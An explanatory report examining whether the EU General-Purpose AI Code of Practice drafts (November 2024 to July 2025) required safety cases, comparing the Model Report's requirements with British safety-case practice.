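# The term "safety case" and the drafts of the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

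## What a safety case is, and what the Code had to deliver

The EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ("the Code") is a voluntary document that offers AI companies one way to show that they comply with the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. It covers general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other firms build into their own products. Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code. They published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final text appeared on 10 July 2025.

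The Code's safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models. A company that signs the Code (a Signatory) commits to explaining in a Safety and Security Model Report why the risk from releasing each of these models is acceptable. Operators of nuclear plants, oil platforms and military aircraft have long written similar justifications, called safety cases. How closely the report resembles a safety case depends on what a safety case has to contain.

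### Claim, argument and evidence

The most widely used definition comes from the UK Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-056. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) repeats it as part of the ministry's online guidance for people who buy military equipment. A safety case is a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" for the safety of a system in a given application and environment. An aircraft may be safe for training flights over Lincolnshire but unsafe for low flying in a desert, so a case that covers only the training flights doesn't show that the aircraft is safe for low flying in the desert.

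The *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, published by the UK's military flying regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, follows the safety engineer Tim Kelly in dividing a safety case into claim, evidence and argument. The claim is that the system is acceptably safe in its setting. The evidence is what people learn about the system by observing, testing, analysing and simulating it. The argument is the explanation of why that evidence supports the claim. Kelly holds that a safety case needs both argument and evidence, because an argument without evidence has no foundation and no amount of evidence explains anything without an argument. In his experience, people most often neglect the argument.

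The manual has a worked example about aircrew. The claim is that the crew are competent for a defined set of tasks. The argument is that they have qualified on an approved course, that they fly often enough to stay in practice, and that examiners reassess them at intervals. Each of those reasons then becomes a smaller claim with its own support. For the claim about staying in practice, the argument is that a supervisor compares each person's flying record with a fixed minimum before every flight, and that the squadron has enough aircraft and flying hours for crews to reach the minimum. The evidence includes the written orders that set the minimum, records of how many aircraft were fit to fly, and proof that supervisors check the logbooks every month, since a logbook supports the claim only if somebody keeps it up to date.

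A test report, by contrast, is only evidence. It records what the testers did and measured, but doesn't establish whether the results are good enough. For example, if an AI model fails a test of whether it can help a novice build a weapon, the failure supports a claim of low risk only if the argument also gives reasons to think that the testers tried hard enough to draw out the ability and that the test resembles the real danger.

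A general risk policy also differs from a safety case in that it is about the organisation. It sets out who makes decisions, how often reviews happen and how much risk the organisation tolerates, and it is the same for every system. The Ministry of Defence calls this a safety management system, and a safety case must include evidence that staff have put it into practice.

British usage also separates the safety case from the safety case report. The case is the whole body of argument and supporting material, which can be vast for a complex system. The report summarises the case at one point in time and refers readers to the full material. ASEMS calls for a series of reports over a project's life, including before user trials, production and entry into service. A single document handed to a regulator on one date is therefore at most a report on a safety case, and the case itself must still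 be maintained afterwards.

Safety cases spread in Britain because detailed rules could not keep up with technology. The Military Aviation Authority traces the change to the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, which replaced piecemeal rules with general goals. Nuclear licensing had already required safety cases since 1965. On 6 July 1988, an explosion and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the disaster led to the offshore safety case regulations of 1992. Under this approach, the operator must make the safety case because it knows the system best, and the regulator examines it.

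A document titled "safety case" may, however, contain no real argument. After an RAF Nimrod aircraft was lost over Afghanistan in 2006, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave reviewed the causes and complained of "warehouses of inaccessible and impenetrable paper". The manual's term for a common failure is the "apologetic" safety case, in which the writers collect whatever evidence they already have and build the best argument it will support. Because a document with a different title can also contain a real argument, searching the Code for "safety case" can settle only part of the question.

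### The duties in the AI Act

The Act places its heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. According to the European Commission's questions and answers on the final Code, systemic risk comes from capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models and that have a significant impact on the EU market. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic calculations).

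Article 55 of the EU AI Act gives these providers four duties. They must "perform model evaluation in accordance with standardised protocols and tools", including adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make the model misbehave. They must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level". They must keep track of serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models. They must also "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

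Article 53, which applies to providers of general-purpose models generally, requires them to write "technical documentation" for each model and keep it current. It must cover how the provider trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found, and the provider must give it to the AI Office on request. Annex XI lists the minimum contents. For a model with systemic risk, these include a detailed description of the provider's evaluation strategies and results, with the criteria, metrics and method for finding limitations. Where applicable, the provider must also describe its adversarial testing, any adaptations such as fine-tuning, and the system architecture.

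Of the three parts of a safety case, this list covers almost entirely evidence. A provider could complete every item of Annex XI without stating that the risk is acceptable or explaining why the results show it. The duty in Article 55 to assess and mitigate risks comes closer to requiring this, because a provider cannot decide how much mitigation is enough without some idea of what level of risk is acceptable. But the Act does not prescribe a form for setting out that judgement.

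That left the form to the Code. Article 56 tells the AI Office to "encourage and facilitate" codes of practice, and to aim for codes that cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55. The matters for a code include the "measures, procedures and modalities" for assessing and managing systemic risks, "including the documentation thereof", all in proportion to the risks. The reference to documentation is the closest the Act comes to a written justification for each model. The term "safety case" does not appear in Articles 53, 55 or 56, or in Annex XI. The drafters therefore had no legal instruction to ask for a safety case, but nothing in the articles prevented them from doing so. Article 56 also directs the AI Office to take "international approaches" into account, which is broad enough to include British safety practice.

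The Code's legal status still limited the drafters' freedom. A provider may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, and a provider that relies on neither must show "alternative adequate means of compliance". EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, describes the Code as non-binding guidance on how to meet duties that the Act states only at a high level. The European Commission maintains that the Code neither creates new obligations nor extends existing ones. On that view, a company can object to any measure in the Code that has no basis in the Act, so a formal safety case would have needed such a basis.

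### How the experts wrote the Code

The AI Office opened the process on 30 July 2024 with a call for participants and a public consultation. The Commission reported in *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) that nearly 1,000 people attended the online opening meeting. They came from model providers, firms that build on those models, industry bodies, civil society and universities. When the third draft came out, the Commission still gave the number of stakeholders as about 1,000. For the whole process, it counted over 1,400 participants, more than 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops.

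This plenary worked in four groups, led by independent experts whom the AI Office appointed. The term "Chairs" refers to all thirteen experts, including the vice-chairs. Nuria Oliver and Alexander Peukert led the first group, on transparency and copyright. The other three covered only models with systemic risk. Matthias Samwald chaired the group on risk assessment, Yoshua Bengio the one on technical mitigation, and Marietje Schaake the one on governance. The written justification for a model involves the subjects of all three, since it has to report an assessment, describe mitigations and go through a company's decision-making.

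The Chairs wrote the drafts. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) lists their sources as 427 submissions to the opening consultation, 354 responses to a survey on the first draft, meetings of the working groups, and meetings with representatives of member states and of the European Parliament. The AI Office gave the Chairs organisational support and legal advice. It had also chosen them, using criteria that included independence and the absence of financial interests.

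Model providers had seats in the plenary and could also attend separate workshops with the Chairs in each drafting round, because they are the "main addressees of the Code", in the words of the European Commission's call for participants. The Commission held the workshops under Chatham House rules, so participants could use what they heard but could not attribute it to anyone. The AI Office wrote high-level minutes for the whole plenary. As a result, outsiders can seldom tell which company asked for what in the workshops, though they can see that a measure changed between two drafts, and often what various groups had published about it.

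The drafts came quickly at first.

| Text | Published | Written comments due |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 28 November 2024 |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 30 March 2025 |
| Final text | 10 July 2025 | none |

The Chairs had three weeks between the close of comments on the first draft and the release of the second. Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues (2024) had called the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* "light in detail" and filled it with open questions. In the second draft they said they had used the short time mainly to clarify and add detail, and they warned readers not to treat anything in it as settled. Of passages that had stayed the same, they wrote that "we simply may not have addressed these aspects yet". The warning applies to every comparison between the drafts. A phrase that survives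 from November to December may be one the Chairs had not yet reached, and a phrase that disappears may have been removed for reasons of length or order rather than because anyone objected to it.

The final text came late, about three weeks before the Act's rules on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. The AI Office had first planned to finish in April, and the deadline in Article 56 was 2 May. In early May the AI Office told participants to expect the Code "ahead of August 2025". LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025) quotes its stated reason, which was to give priority to the longer feedback cycles that all stakeholders had requested. *AI model providers to see EU code of practice in July* (Newman, 2025), published by the news service MLex, reported instead that the Commission wanted to align the Code with its guidelines on general-purpose models and to secure the support of the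 big AI companies, while the US government was applying pressure. The two accounts are compatible, and neither ties the delay to the justification that companies must write for each model.

### One policy per company, one report per model

The Chairs split the written part of a company's safety work into two documents, which already appear on the contents page of the first draft as the Safety and Security Framework (Measure 7) and the Safety and Security Report (Measure 13). The report became the Model Report in the second draft.

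The Framework is the company's standing policy for all its models in scope. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a guide to the final text, a Signatory uses it to set out how it assesses and mitigates systemic risk and who is responsible for what. The Signatory also defines risk tiers, which are levels of risk or capability fixed in advance, and describes the mitigations for each. It must say when it expects its models to pass the highest tier they have reached so far. The company must confirm the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model meets the systemic-risk threshold, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. After that, it reviews the Framework at least once a year.

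The Model Report covers one model. It describes how the company identified and analysed the model's risks, what it did to reduce them, and what outside evaluators found. The company sends the report to the AI Office before releasing the model and updates it as the risks change. The AI Office has had the power to fine providers since 2 August 2026.

In the vocabulary of British safety engineering, the Framework resembles a safety management system and the Model Report resembles a safety case report. The match is loose, because the Model Report claims that a model's risk is acceptable, but the company defines "acceptable" in its Framework. British military aviation has a comparable arrangement. According to the Military Aviation Authority, the person who answers for the risk decides what counts as acceptably safe, and must confirm that every risk is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable.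 But the ministry sets the test that person must apply. Under the Code, the company writes the test as well, so anyone checking the claim in a Model Report also needs the Framework.

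## What the four texts called the document

Neither of the first two drafts of the Code contains the term "safety case", so the Chairs could not have dropped it from them. The Chairs called the document a Safety and Security Report in the first draft. They renamed it the Safety and Security Model Report in the second and kept that name through the final text. Their published reason for the change does not concern safety cases.

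### The search for the term

Engineers also use the term "assurance case" for the same kind of structured argument as a "safety case", though it may be about other properties, such as security or reliability. The Chairs could have asked for the same thing under either name.

Neither phrase occurs in the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The word "case" appears in ordinary expressions such as "use case" and "in the case of". "Assurance" comes closer, but the Chairs used it for activities rather than a document. In Sub-Measure 12.2, on protecting a model's unreleased weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), assurance comes from simulated attacks and accredited security reviews. In Sub-Measure 17.1, it comes from independent experts who test a model before deployment.

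The Chairs also did not ask participants what form the report should take. They placed boxes of open questions after many measures in the first draft, for instance on what counts as a serious incident and who would make a suitable outside evaluator, but Measure 13, which introduces the report, has no such box. The nearest question is under Measure 21, where they asked what a standard template for a company's documentation might look like and how it could cut costs for smaller providers.

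The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* is much longer but also contains neither phrase. It uses "assurance" more often, as the heading for a set of security checks (Measure 12.2) and, in Commitment 14, to describe the work of staff who check independently whether the company manages risk adequately. Measure 11.1 lists "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees" on a model's behaviour as one of six types of mitigation that companies might consider, alongside filtering training data and restricting access to vetted users, though these guarantees sound like a very demanding kind of safety case. The wording is closest to the vocabulary of safety cases in Measure 5.3, which calls for reasoning that links the evidence to the company's "safety and security claim(s)".

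The Chairs published the third draft in several parts. The main document, Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues' *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), contains an opening statement, a list of principles and 18 commitments, most of them a paragraph or two long. The detailed measures are in separate documents. Neither phrase occurs in the main document, the transparency and copyright sections, or the measures on the Framework and on assessing risk during development (II.1.1 to II.2.2). The Framework measures would have been a natural place for the term, since they require a company to describe and justify its criteria for deciding that a risk is acceptable.

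These results do not cover the glossary for the safety and security section or the measures under Commitment II.8, which set out what goes into the Model Report. If "safety case" occurs in either place, that is its first appearance in a published draft of the Code. The main document has only one sentence on the Model Report, so not finding the term there is little evidence that the detailed measures omit it.

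In the final text, the Chairs put the rules for the most capable models in a separate chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025). Its title page lists the same nine experts who signed the introduction to the third draft's safety and security section. Commitment 7 covers the report.

| Text | Date | Name of the document | Provision | Does "safety case" occur? |
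|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | Safety and Security Report | Measure 13 | No |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | Safety and Security Model Report | Commitment 5 | No |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | Safety and Security Model Report | Commitment II.8 | Not in the commitments or the Framework measures; not established for the rest |
| Final text | 10 July 2025 | Safety and Security Model Report | Commitment 7 | Not established |

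The term might also have entered the discussion through papers the AI Office sent to participants. Its opening consultation closed in September 2024, before the Chairs began work in October. After the first draft came out, participants received the *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024), which invited comments on each section, measure and sub-measure. A question about safety cases in the consultation or the survey would be good evidence that the AI Office had the idea in mind, but it would not show that the Chairs had put the term into the Code and later removed it.

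### From Safety and Security Report to Model Report

In the first draft, the Chairs gave the company's policy and the report on a model almost the same name, shortened to SSF and SSR. Both abbreviations recur throughout the draft, sometimes side by side, as in Measure 17, where outside experts might review "the SSF and SSR". A reader can't tell from the names that the SSF covers a whole company and the SSR covers a single model.

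The second draft has boxes in which the Chairs explained their changes since the first. In the box on Commitment 5, they wrote that they had renamed the report to "emphasize the model-level nature of these reports" while keeping "a clear connection to the Framework". In the new name, "Model" marks what the document is about, and "Safety and Security" still matches the title of the Framework. The second draft describes the Model Report as an "instantiation" of following the Framework, meaning it records how the company applied its general policy to one model. The Chairs also replaced the two abbreviations with "Framework" and "Model Report".

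The Chairs gave no other reason for the new name and did not attribute it to a request from participants. In nearby passages, they reported two complaints. Some respondents had found the scope and structure of the Framework unclear, and the Chairs gave this as a reason for clarifying Commitment 4. Others had objected to a rule that the report sent to the AI Office must be the same as the one the company used internally, and the Chairs removed that rule. Confusion about the Framework may also have contributed to the renaming, since a clearer name for one document helps readers understand the other, but the Chairs did not make that connection.

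The new name made it clearer that each report covers a particular model, but the first draft already required this. Under its Measure 13, a company had to write a report for any model with systemic risk that it developed, and to set out the assessments "for the model". In the same commitment, the second draft narrowed the requirement from models that a company develops to models that it places on the EU market. Neither the new name nor the Chairs' note on it mentions this narrower scope.

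The provision numbers can be similarly misleading. Between the first and second drafts, the Chairs reordered the provisions and renamed the levels of the Code, so that measures became commitments and sub-measures became measures. Measure 13 thus became Commitment 5 without becoming less important. In the first draft, the report is in the part on technical risk mitigation, between the measure on mitigations and the one on deciding whether to proceed. In the second, it comes straight after the Framework and before all of the risk assessment provisions, which fits the link the Chairs wanted to stress between the report and the Framework.

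The report moved again in the third draft, where it follows risk assessment and mitigation. In the Chairs' model outline for a company's Framework, the report now falls under governance, together with serious incidents, outside assessors and publication. The "II" in "II.8" marks the commitments that apply only to models with systemic risk, and the number became 7 once those commitments had their own chapter. The Chairs described streamlining the structure as one of their main aims for the third draft, but did not specifically explain the report's new position.

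By then the Code also had a document with a similar name, the "Model Documentation". Providers produce it by filling in the Model Documentation Form, which the Chairs created for the transparency section of the third draft. It is the technical documentation that Article 53 requires, and it covers basic facts such as training data, computing resources and energy use. Some open-source models are exempt. The document in the Code that resembles a safety case is the Model Report, not the Model Documentation.

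### Whether the Chairs dropped the term

The first and second drafts did not contain the term "safety case", so the Chairs could have removed it only between the third draft and the final text. To do that, they would have had to introduce it in the third draft and delete it within four months.

The Chairs did not adopt the term "safety case" in either of the first two drafts, so it is wrong to say that the Code began by asking for safety cases and that the Chairs then softened the language. They may have used the term in a working version before 14 November 2024, but confirming this would require that version or an account from someone who saw it.

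The Chairs also made cuts that did not involve the words "safety case", though a reader who remembers one of them might mistake it for the loss of the safety case. After the first draft, they dropped the name "Safety and Security Report" and the rule that the AI Office must receive the same report as the company's own decision-makers. In the third draft, they removed all key performance indicators, which were measurable targets attached to many of the provisions. One target in the second draft was that the Model Report should compare the risk with and without mitigations for 100 per cent of the risks the company had identified. The Chairs told stakeholders not to expect any such indicators in the final Code and wrote that they had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead. Removing the rule and the indicators affected what a company had to write or how the AI Office could check it, which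 makes these cuts more consequential than a change of title.

Calling the Model Report a safety case is a different kind of claim, which the word search cannot refute. The claim depends on what the Code requires a company to argue, and Measure 5.3 is better evidence for it than the report's title.

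## The argument that a model's risk is acceptable

Measure 5.3 of the second draft was the first provision in the published texts that required a company to connect its evidence to a conclusion. The first draft had called mainly for results. Under the final text, a company must justify the conclusion that the model's risks are acceptable, and must describe its safety margins and the developments that would invalidate the justification. The requirement to give an argument therefore became stronger overall, although the Chairs dropped some parts of it, including the explicit link between evidence and claims and the duty to reduce a risk further once it is acceptable.

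This comparison divides a safety case into seven parts. Two are the argument and the evidence. The top claim, for example that the risk of releasing a model is acceptable, rests on sub-claims, such as that the model can't break into a well-defended network without human help. The context states which versions, users and uses the claim covers. Counter-arguments are reasons to think the claim is false, which the writers set out and answer. Confidence is how sure they then are of the claim. It differs from the level of risk, since a company may estimate that a risk is very low and still be quite unsure of the estimate.

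### Results without a conclusion

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* set out most of the report's contents in four sub-measures. The company had to give the results of its risk assessment before and after mitigations (13.2), the results of its tests of safety (13.3) and security (13.4) mitigations, and any cost-benefit analysis it had used to justify release (13.5). Sub-Measure 13.6 also required enough scientific detail for an independent reader to assess the company's methods.

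None of these provisions required the company to state a conclusion or explain why the results supported it. A company could have met the first three with tables of scores alone.

The standard for judging the results was in the Framework. Sub-Measure 9.3 required the company to sort dangerous capabilities and other sources of risk into tiers of severity, including at least one at which the risk would be intolerable without safeguards. Measure 12 required it to match each tier with mitigations that would keep the risk below the intolerable level. A reader with both documents could have argued that the model fell into a particular tier, that the Framework prescribed certain mitigations for that tier, and that the tests showed they worked. But the company would not have committed itself to any step of that argument.

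The standard was also unfinished. In a box of open questions, the Chairs asked what the tiers should be, whether a consensus on them was forming, and whether "severity" was a confusing word for them, since risk combines severity with probability. Because so little was settled about how much risk is too much, a company would have had little to judge an argument against. This may be why the first draft stopped at results, though the Chairs did not give that reason.

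### The chain of reasoning

Measure 5.3 of the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* required the company to give a "clear chain of reasoning" linking the evidence in the Model Report to the "safety and security claim(s)" behind its decision to deploy the model.

The Chairs presented this provision as a replacement for the deleted rule that the AI Office must receive the same report as the company's own decision-makers. Respondents had called that rule onerous and warned that it would harm internal decisions, for example if legal departments insisted on strict approval before staff could research systemic risks. The Chairs did not mention safety cases when they explained the change.

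Under the old rule, the AI Office would have read what the company's decision-makers read, but under Measure 5.3 the company could write a separate account for the AI Office, possibly after the decision. That leaves room for an "apologetic" safety case, written to fit the evidence already at hand. The measure's wording partly guards against this, because the company had to give the reasoning it "used to justify" the decision, which would exclude a better argument that someone thought of later.

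The evidence came from Measure 5.2, which covered the results of the risk assessment, a comparison of the risk with and without mitigations, the limitations of those mitigations, and any departures from rigorous testing. The company made the claims that this evidence was meant to support. As an example of a justification, the Chairs suggested showing that mitigations bring the model's risk below the unacceptable tier.

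Because the company chose its own safety claims, it could have chosen easy ones. For example, it could have claimed that "our filter blocks 98 per cent of the harmful requests in our test set" and supported this with sound reasoning from its evidence, without asking whether the other 2 per cent mattered. Commitment 9 limited this freedom by requiring the company to compare its results with its risk tiers and assess at least whether the level of risk was acceptable. But the Chairs had put the duty to make that assessment and the duty to give reasons in different commitments, and Measure 5.3 did not refer to Commitment 9.

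### A fixed claim

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists two items in its commitment on the Model Report (II.8): the results of risk assessment and mitigation, and "justifications of decisions to make the model in question available on the market". The commitment does not use the phrase "chain of reasoning", though the detailed measures under it may still have called for one.

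The third draft did put the evidence in a form that could support a conclusion about acceptability. Under Measure II.3.2, the company had to develop at least one scenario for each risk it selected, describing how the model could lead to the harm. Under Measure II.4.1, it had to estimate the risk in a form it could compare with its acceptance criteria, the rules in its Framework for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, and use numbers where possible and appropriate. One of the Chairs' sample results was "our model has an X% likelihood of causing €Y in losses" from a given risk. For the main types of risk, the company also had to use its best efforts to define indicators, metrics that show how close a model is to a risk tier.

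Together, these steps form the basic parts of an argument. The scenario describes how the harm would come about, the estimate measures the risk, and the criterion sets the limit. Commitment II.5 required the company to compare the estimate with the limit, but only "to inform" its decision. In its *Comments on the Third Code of Practice Draft* (2025), Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models, praised the acceptance criteria for making the process behind release decisions more transparent, and the evidence requirements for their scientific grounding.

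Measure 7.2 of the final text requires the Model Report to contain a "detailed justification for why the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable", so a company can no longer argue for a narrower conclusion. Under Measure 4.1, the company must also determine that each risk it has identified is acceptable, as well as the overall risk. Every company must consider four risks: attacks or accidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials; loss of control over a model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. A full report therefore has to support at least five conclusions, one for each of these risks and one for the overall risk.

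Finding each of the four risks acceptable does not show that the total risk is acceptable. If a company accepted a 1 per cent chance of disaster from each of four independent risks, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 3.9 per cent, which it might not accept. Measure 4.1 requires the company to describe how it judges the overall risk, but the Chairs did not prescribe a way of combining the risks.

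The final text splits the argument into two parts, and both must be correct for the conclusion to hold. In the Framework, the company justifies the general rule that a model meeting its criteria has acceptable risk. In the Model Report, it shows that the particular model meets those criteria.

The Chairs made the company's conclusion more demanding but gave less precise instructions for reaching it, since Measure 7.2 does not repeat Measure 5.3's wording about linking evidence to claims. A company would find it hard to write a detailed justification without using its evidence, which Measure 7.3 requires in the same report. Still, under the second draft, the AI Office could have cited a missing link between a test result and a claim as a breach of an explicit requirement. Under the final text, it would first have to argue that a justification without that link is not "detailed".

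The drafters made a similar trade-off in the risk tiers. Measure 4.2 of the second draft required companies to define an unacceptable tier for every identified risk, explain their choice, and follow any AI Office guidance on what level was unacceptable. Where possible, they also had to define their tiers on a fixed scale that allowed comparison between companies. The final text requires tiers that are measurable and based on the model's capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. These are easier to check than the second draft's looser options, which included harmful scenarios and expected harm. But companies no longer have to label any tier unacceptable, and Measure 4.1 no longer calls for a common scale. Two companies could therefore justify releasing equally dangerous models by measuring them against different limits.

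The Chairs also dropped the duty to keep reducing risk once it was below the limit. In the first draft, the company had to describe how it would minimise risk below the intolerable level. In the second, it had to keep risk below the unacceptable level and mitigate what remained "appropriately". The third draft's Commitment II.6 still included a promise to "further reduce systemic risk as appropriate". The final text requires mitigations that make the risks acceptable, and Commitments 4 and 5 contain no duty to reduce them further. The British military's requirement to make each risk as low as reasonably practicable is stricter, because under the Code a company that has met its own limit doesn't have to explain why it left out a cheap extra safeguard.

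### Safety margins

A safety margin is the gap that a company leaves between the assessed risk and the unacceptable level, to allow for error. The first draft's provisions on tiers, mitigations and the report do not mention one. The closest provision was Sub-Measure 10.9, which required a company sharing evaluation results with the AI Office to report the uncertainty of those results and the limitations of its methods. A company could have reported a large uncertainty and then ignored it when deciding whether the model's risk was below the unacceptable level.

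The second draft required safety margins in two places. If a company expected mitigations to bring an unacceptable risk down to an acceptable level, Measure 4.3 required it to allow for "a margin of safety" when justifying that expectation in its Framework. Measure 10.10 required a company to define a "considerable safety margin" when it used test results to match mitigations to risk tiers. This margin had to account for the possibility that testers had not drawn out the model's full ability, for possible improvements to the model after release, and for uncertainty in the evidence as a whole. Measure 5.3 did not mention margins, so a company had to discuss them in the Model Report only if its reasoning depended on them.

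None of the third draft's commitments refers to a margin. But Measure II.4.6 required testers to find the upper limit of the model's "current and reasonably foreseeable capabilities", which builds part of the margin into the measurement. A company that measures the upper limit has less need to add points to the result afterwards, but if the measurement turns out too low, it has less to show the AI Office.

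The final text gives margins their strongest position, because under Measure 4.1 the company must incorporate one when it decides whether a risk is acceptable, and Measure 7.2 requires details of it in the report. Samwald and colleagues list the uncertainties that the margin must take into account:

- changes in the source of the risk, such as capabilities that improve after the assessment;
- weaknesses in the assessment, such as tests that failed to bring out the model's abilities, or a poor record for similar assessments in the past;
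- weaknesses in the mitigations, which users may get around, switch off or subvert.

The reference to past assessments is new. If a company's earlier models turned out to be more capable after release than its tests had suggested, it should leave a wider margin for the next one. The adjective describing the margin also changed, from "considerable" to "appropriate". "Considerable" suggested that a token margin would not be enough, whereas a company with reasons can defend a very small margin as "appropriate". But the company also has to disclose the margin and show that it has considered each kind of uncertainty, which gives the AI Office more to test than the wording alone. No version of the Code sets a minimum margin or a formula for calculating one.

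### Conditions that would undo the argument

An argument that a model's risk is acceptable can go out of date, for example when users discover a new way to get past the model's safeguards. The first draft required the company to update its report after a major change in circumstances or when it had reason to doubt earlier results, but did not require it to say in advance which changes would matter.

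Measure 5.3 of the second draft introduced a requirement that the Model Report state the "conditions under which its conclusions would no longer hold". For instance, a company might write that its conclusion held only while the model had no access to tools for running code on other computers. Measure 4.3 also required the Framework to describe when mitigations were likely to fail.

The final text limits the list to "reasonably foreseeable" conditions, which excuses a company for missing a development that nobody could have expected. But it also gives the list a practical effect, because Measure 7.6 includes the occurrence of a listed condition among its examples of grounds for updating the Model Report. Samwald and colleagues add other examples, including new tools, more computing power at the time of use, a serious incident with a similar model, and a better evaluation method that casts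 doubt on earlier tests. The clause is therefore stronger than in the second draft, which also required a company to reassess a model after major changes but did not tie that duty to the conditions the company had written down.

The link gives companies an incentive to keep the list short, since each condition on it could create more work. The other grounds in Measure 7.6 weaken this incentive because they apply whether or not a company lists them.

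A company can state what would undo its argument later, such as someone publishing a new way around its safeguards, without giving reasons to think the argument is wrong now, such as its testers being less skilled than real attackers. None of the four texts expressly requires a company to collect and answer the best objections to its argument. Measure 16.1 of the second draft came closest by requiring a company to state in its Model Report any disagreement with outside assessors. The final text instead requires the company to include any available reports from outside evaluators and explain whether and how their input informed its decision.

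### The cost-benefit clause

Sub-Measure 13.5 of the first draft required a company to include a cost-benefit analysis in its report only if it used one to justify release. This mattered because Sub-Measure 14.2 let a company describe conditions under which it could still release a model that, under its own Framework, it should not release. The Chairs gave better mitigations and the presentation of a cost-benefit analysis as examples. The rigour of the analysis had to suit the tier of risk.

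This allowed a company to concede that a model was dangerous and still justify releasing it by arguing that its benefits were worth the danger. It is unclear how much risk a company could justify this way. Measure 12 required mitigations designed to keep risk below the intolerable level, so on a narrow reading benefits could justify only risks below that level. But Sub-Measure 14.2 itself did not exclude models above it.

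In the second draft, the Chairs removed this option. Under Measure 13.2, a company that had decided not to proceed had to implement mitigations and then demonstrate that the risks were below the unacceptable level and appropriately mitigated. The Model Report no longer had an entry for cost-benefit analysis. Measure 5.3 only encouraged companies to consider the potential benefits of deploying a model, and Measure 11.2 only encouraged them to take account of benefits lost through mitigations. Measure 10.9 still mentioned "cost-benefit analysis", but for deciding how much access evaluators should have to a model's inner workings, given the danger to security.

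The commitments in the third draft do not include benefits as a ground for release, and no provision of the final text allows a company to weigh benefits against an unacceptable risk. Samwald and colleagues mention benefits in a recital that encourages companies to develop precise mitigations, such as ones that reduce biosecurity risks without unduly limiting useful biomedical abilities. This recital concerns the choice of safeguards and does not change the limit on risk.

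The Chairs' reason for removing the cost-benefit clause is unknown. Their notes on the changes name nobody who objected to the clause or defended it. In the note on Commitment 13, they described two major changes made in response to feedback. They added more detail on the decision process, including staged releases, and clarified that companies need not seek outside input into their decisions. Neither change explains the removal, and the note on Commitment 5 does not mention it. Responses to the survey on the first draft may contain arguments for or against the clause, but the Chairs did not cite any.

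One argument for the clause is that a model that can find security flaws helps the people who repair software as well as the people who attack it, so keeping it off the market would withhold that help. The first draft's introduction to the systemic-risk measures also called for proportionality that took account of "both benefits and risks". But the company would have estimated both itself and earned income from the release, while other people would have borne much of the harm. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, without similarly mentioning benefits.

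Removing the clause strengthened the demand for an argument, because a company that can fall back on benefits doesn't have to fully show that the risk is acceptable. It also made some reasoning harder to see, because a company that weighs expected benefits when it decides in its criteria how much risk to accept no longer has a specific duty to disclose that calculation. The AI Office would have to look for it in the Framework's justification of the criteria, or in the account of how the company reached its decision, which Measure 7.2 also requires.

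### Which parts of a safety case each text covers

In the table, "required" means the company had to include the part in its report. "Implied" means the company needed the part to meet another provision. "Partly" means the text covers some of what engineers would expect. The third-draft column covers that draft's commitments and its measures on identifying and analysing risk; the measures under Commitment II.8 may require more.

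| Part of a safety case | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top claim | Implied: the report is the basis for the decision (13) | Required, but the company chooses it (5.3) | Implied by the justification of release (II.8) | Required and fixed: the risks are acceptable (7.2) |
| Sub-claims | Implied by the tiers (9.3) | Implied by the tiers for each risk (4.2) | Implied by a scenario and an estimate for each risk (II.3.2, II.4.1) | Required for each risk and for the total (4.1, 7.2) |
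| Argument | Omitted, apart from any cost-benefit analysis (13.5) | Required as a "chain of reasoning" (5.3) | Required as "justifications" (II.8) | Required as a "detailed justification" (7.2) |
| Evidence | Required (13.2 to 13.4) | Required (5.2) | Required (II.8) | Required (7.3) |
| Stated context | Implied: tests must reflect planned use (10.5, 10.6) | Implied by the Annex XI documentation (5.6) | Implied: tests must reflect foreseeable use (II.4.7) | Required (7.1, 7.3) |
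| Counter-arguments | Omitted | Partly: defeating conditions and disagreements with assessors (5.3, 16.1) | Not in the commitments | Partly: defeating conditions (7.2) |
| Confidence | Partly: uncertainty of results (10.9) | Partly: uncertainty and margins (10.3, 10.10) | Not in the commitments | Partly: margins and assumptions (7.2, 7.3) |

The final text is much more specific about the context of the claim. Measure 7.1 requires the company to describe the model's past and expected uses, and to list the versions it is releasing and how their risks and mitigations differ. Measure 7.3 requires it to explain its assumptions and uncertainties about how others will build the model into their products. A justification for a version with filters would therefore not automatically cover a version without them.

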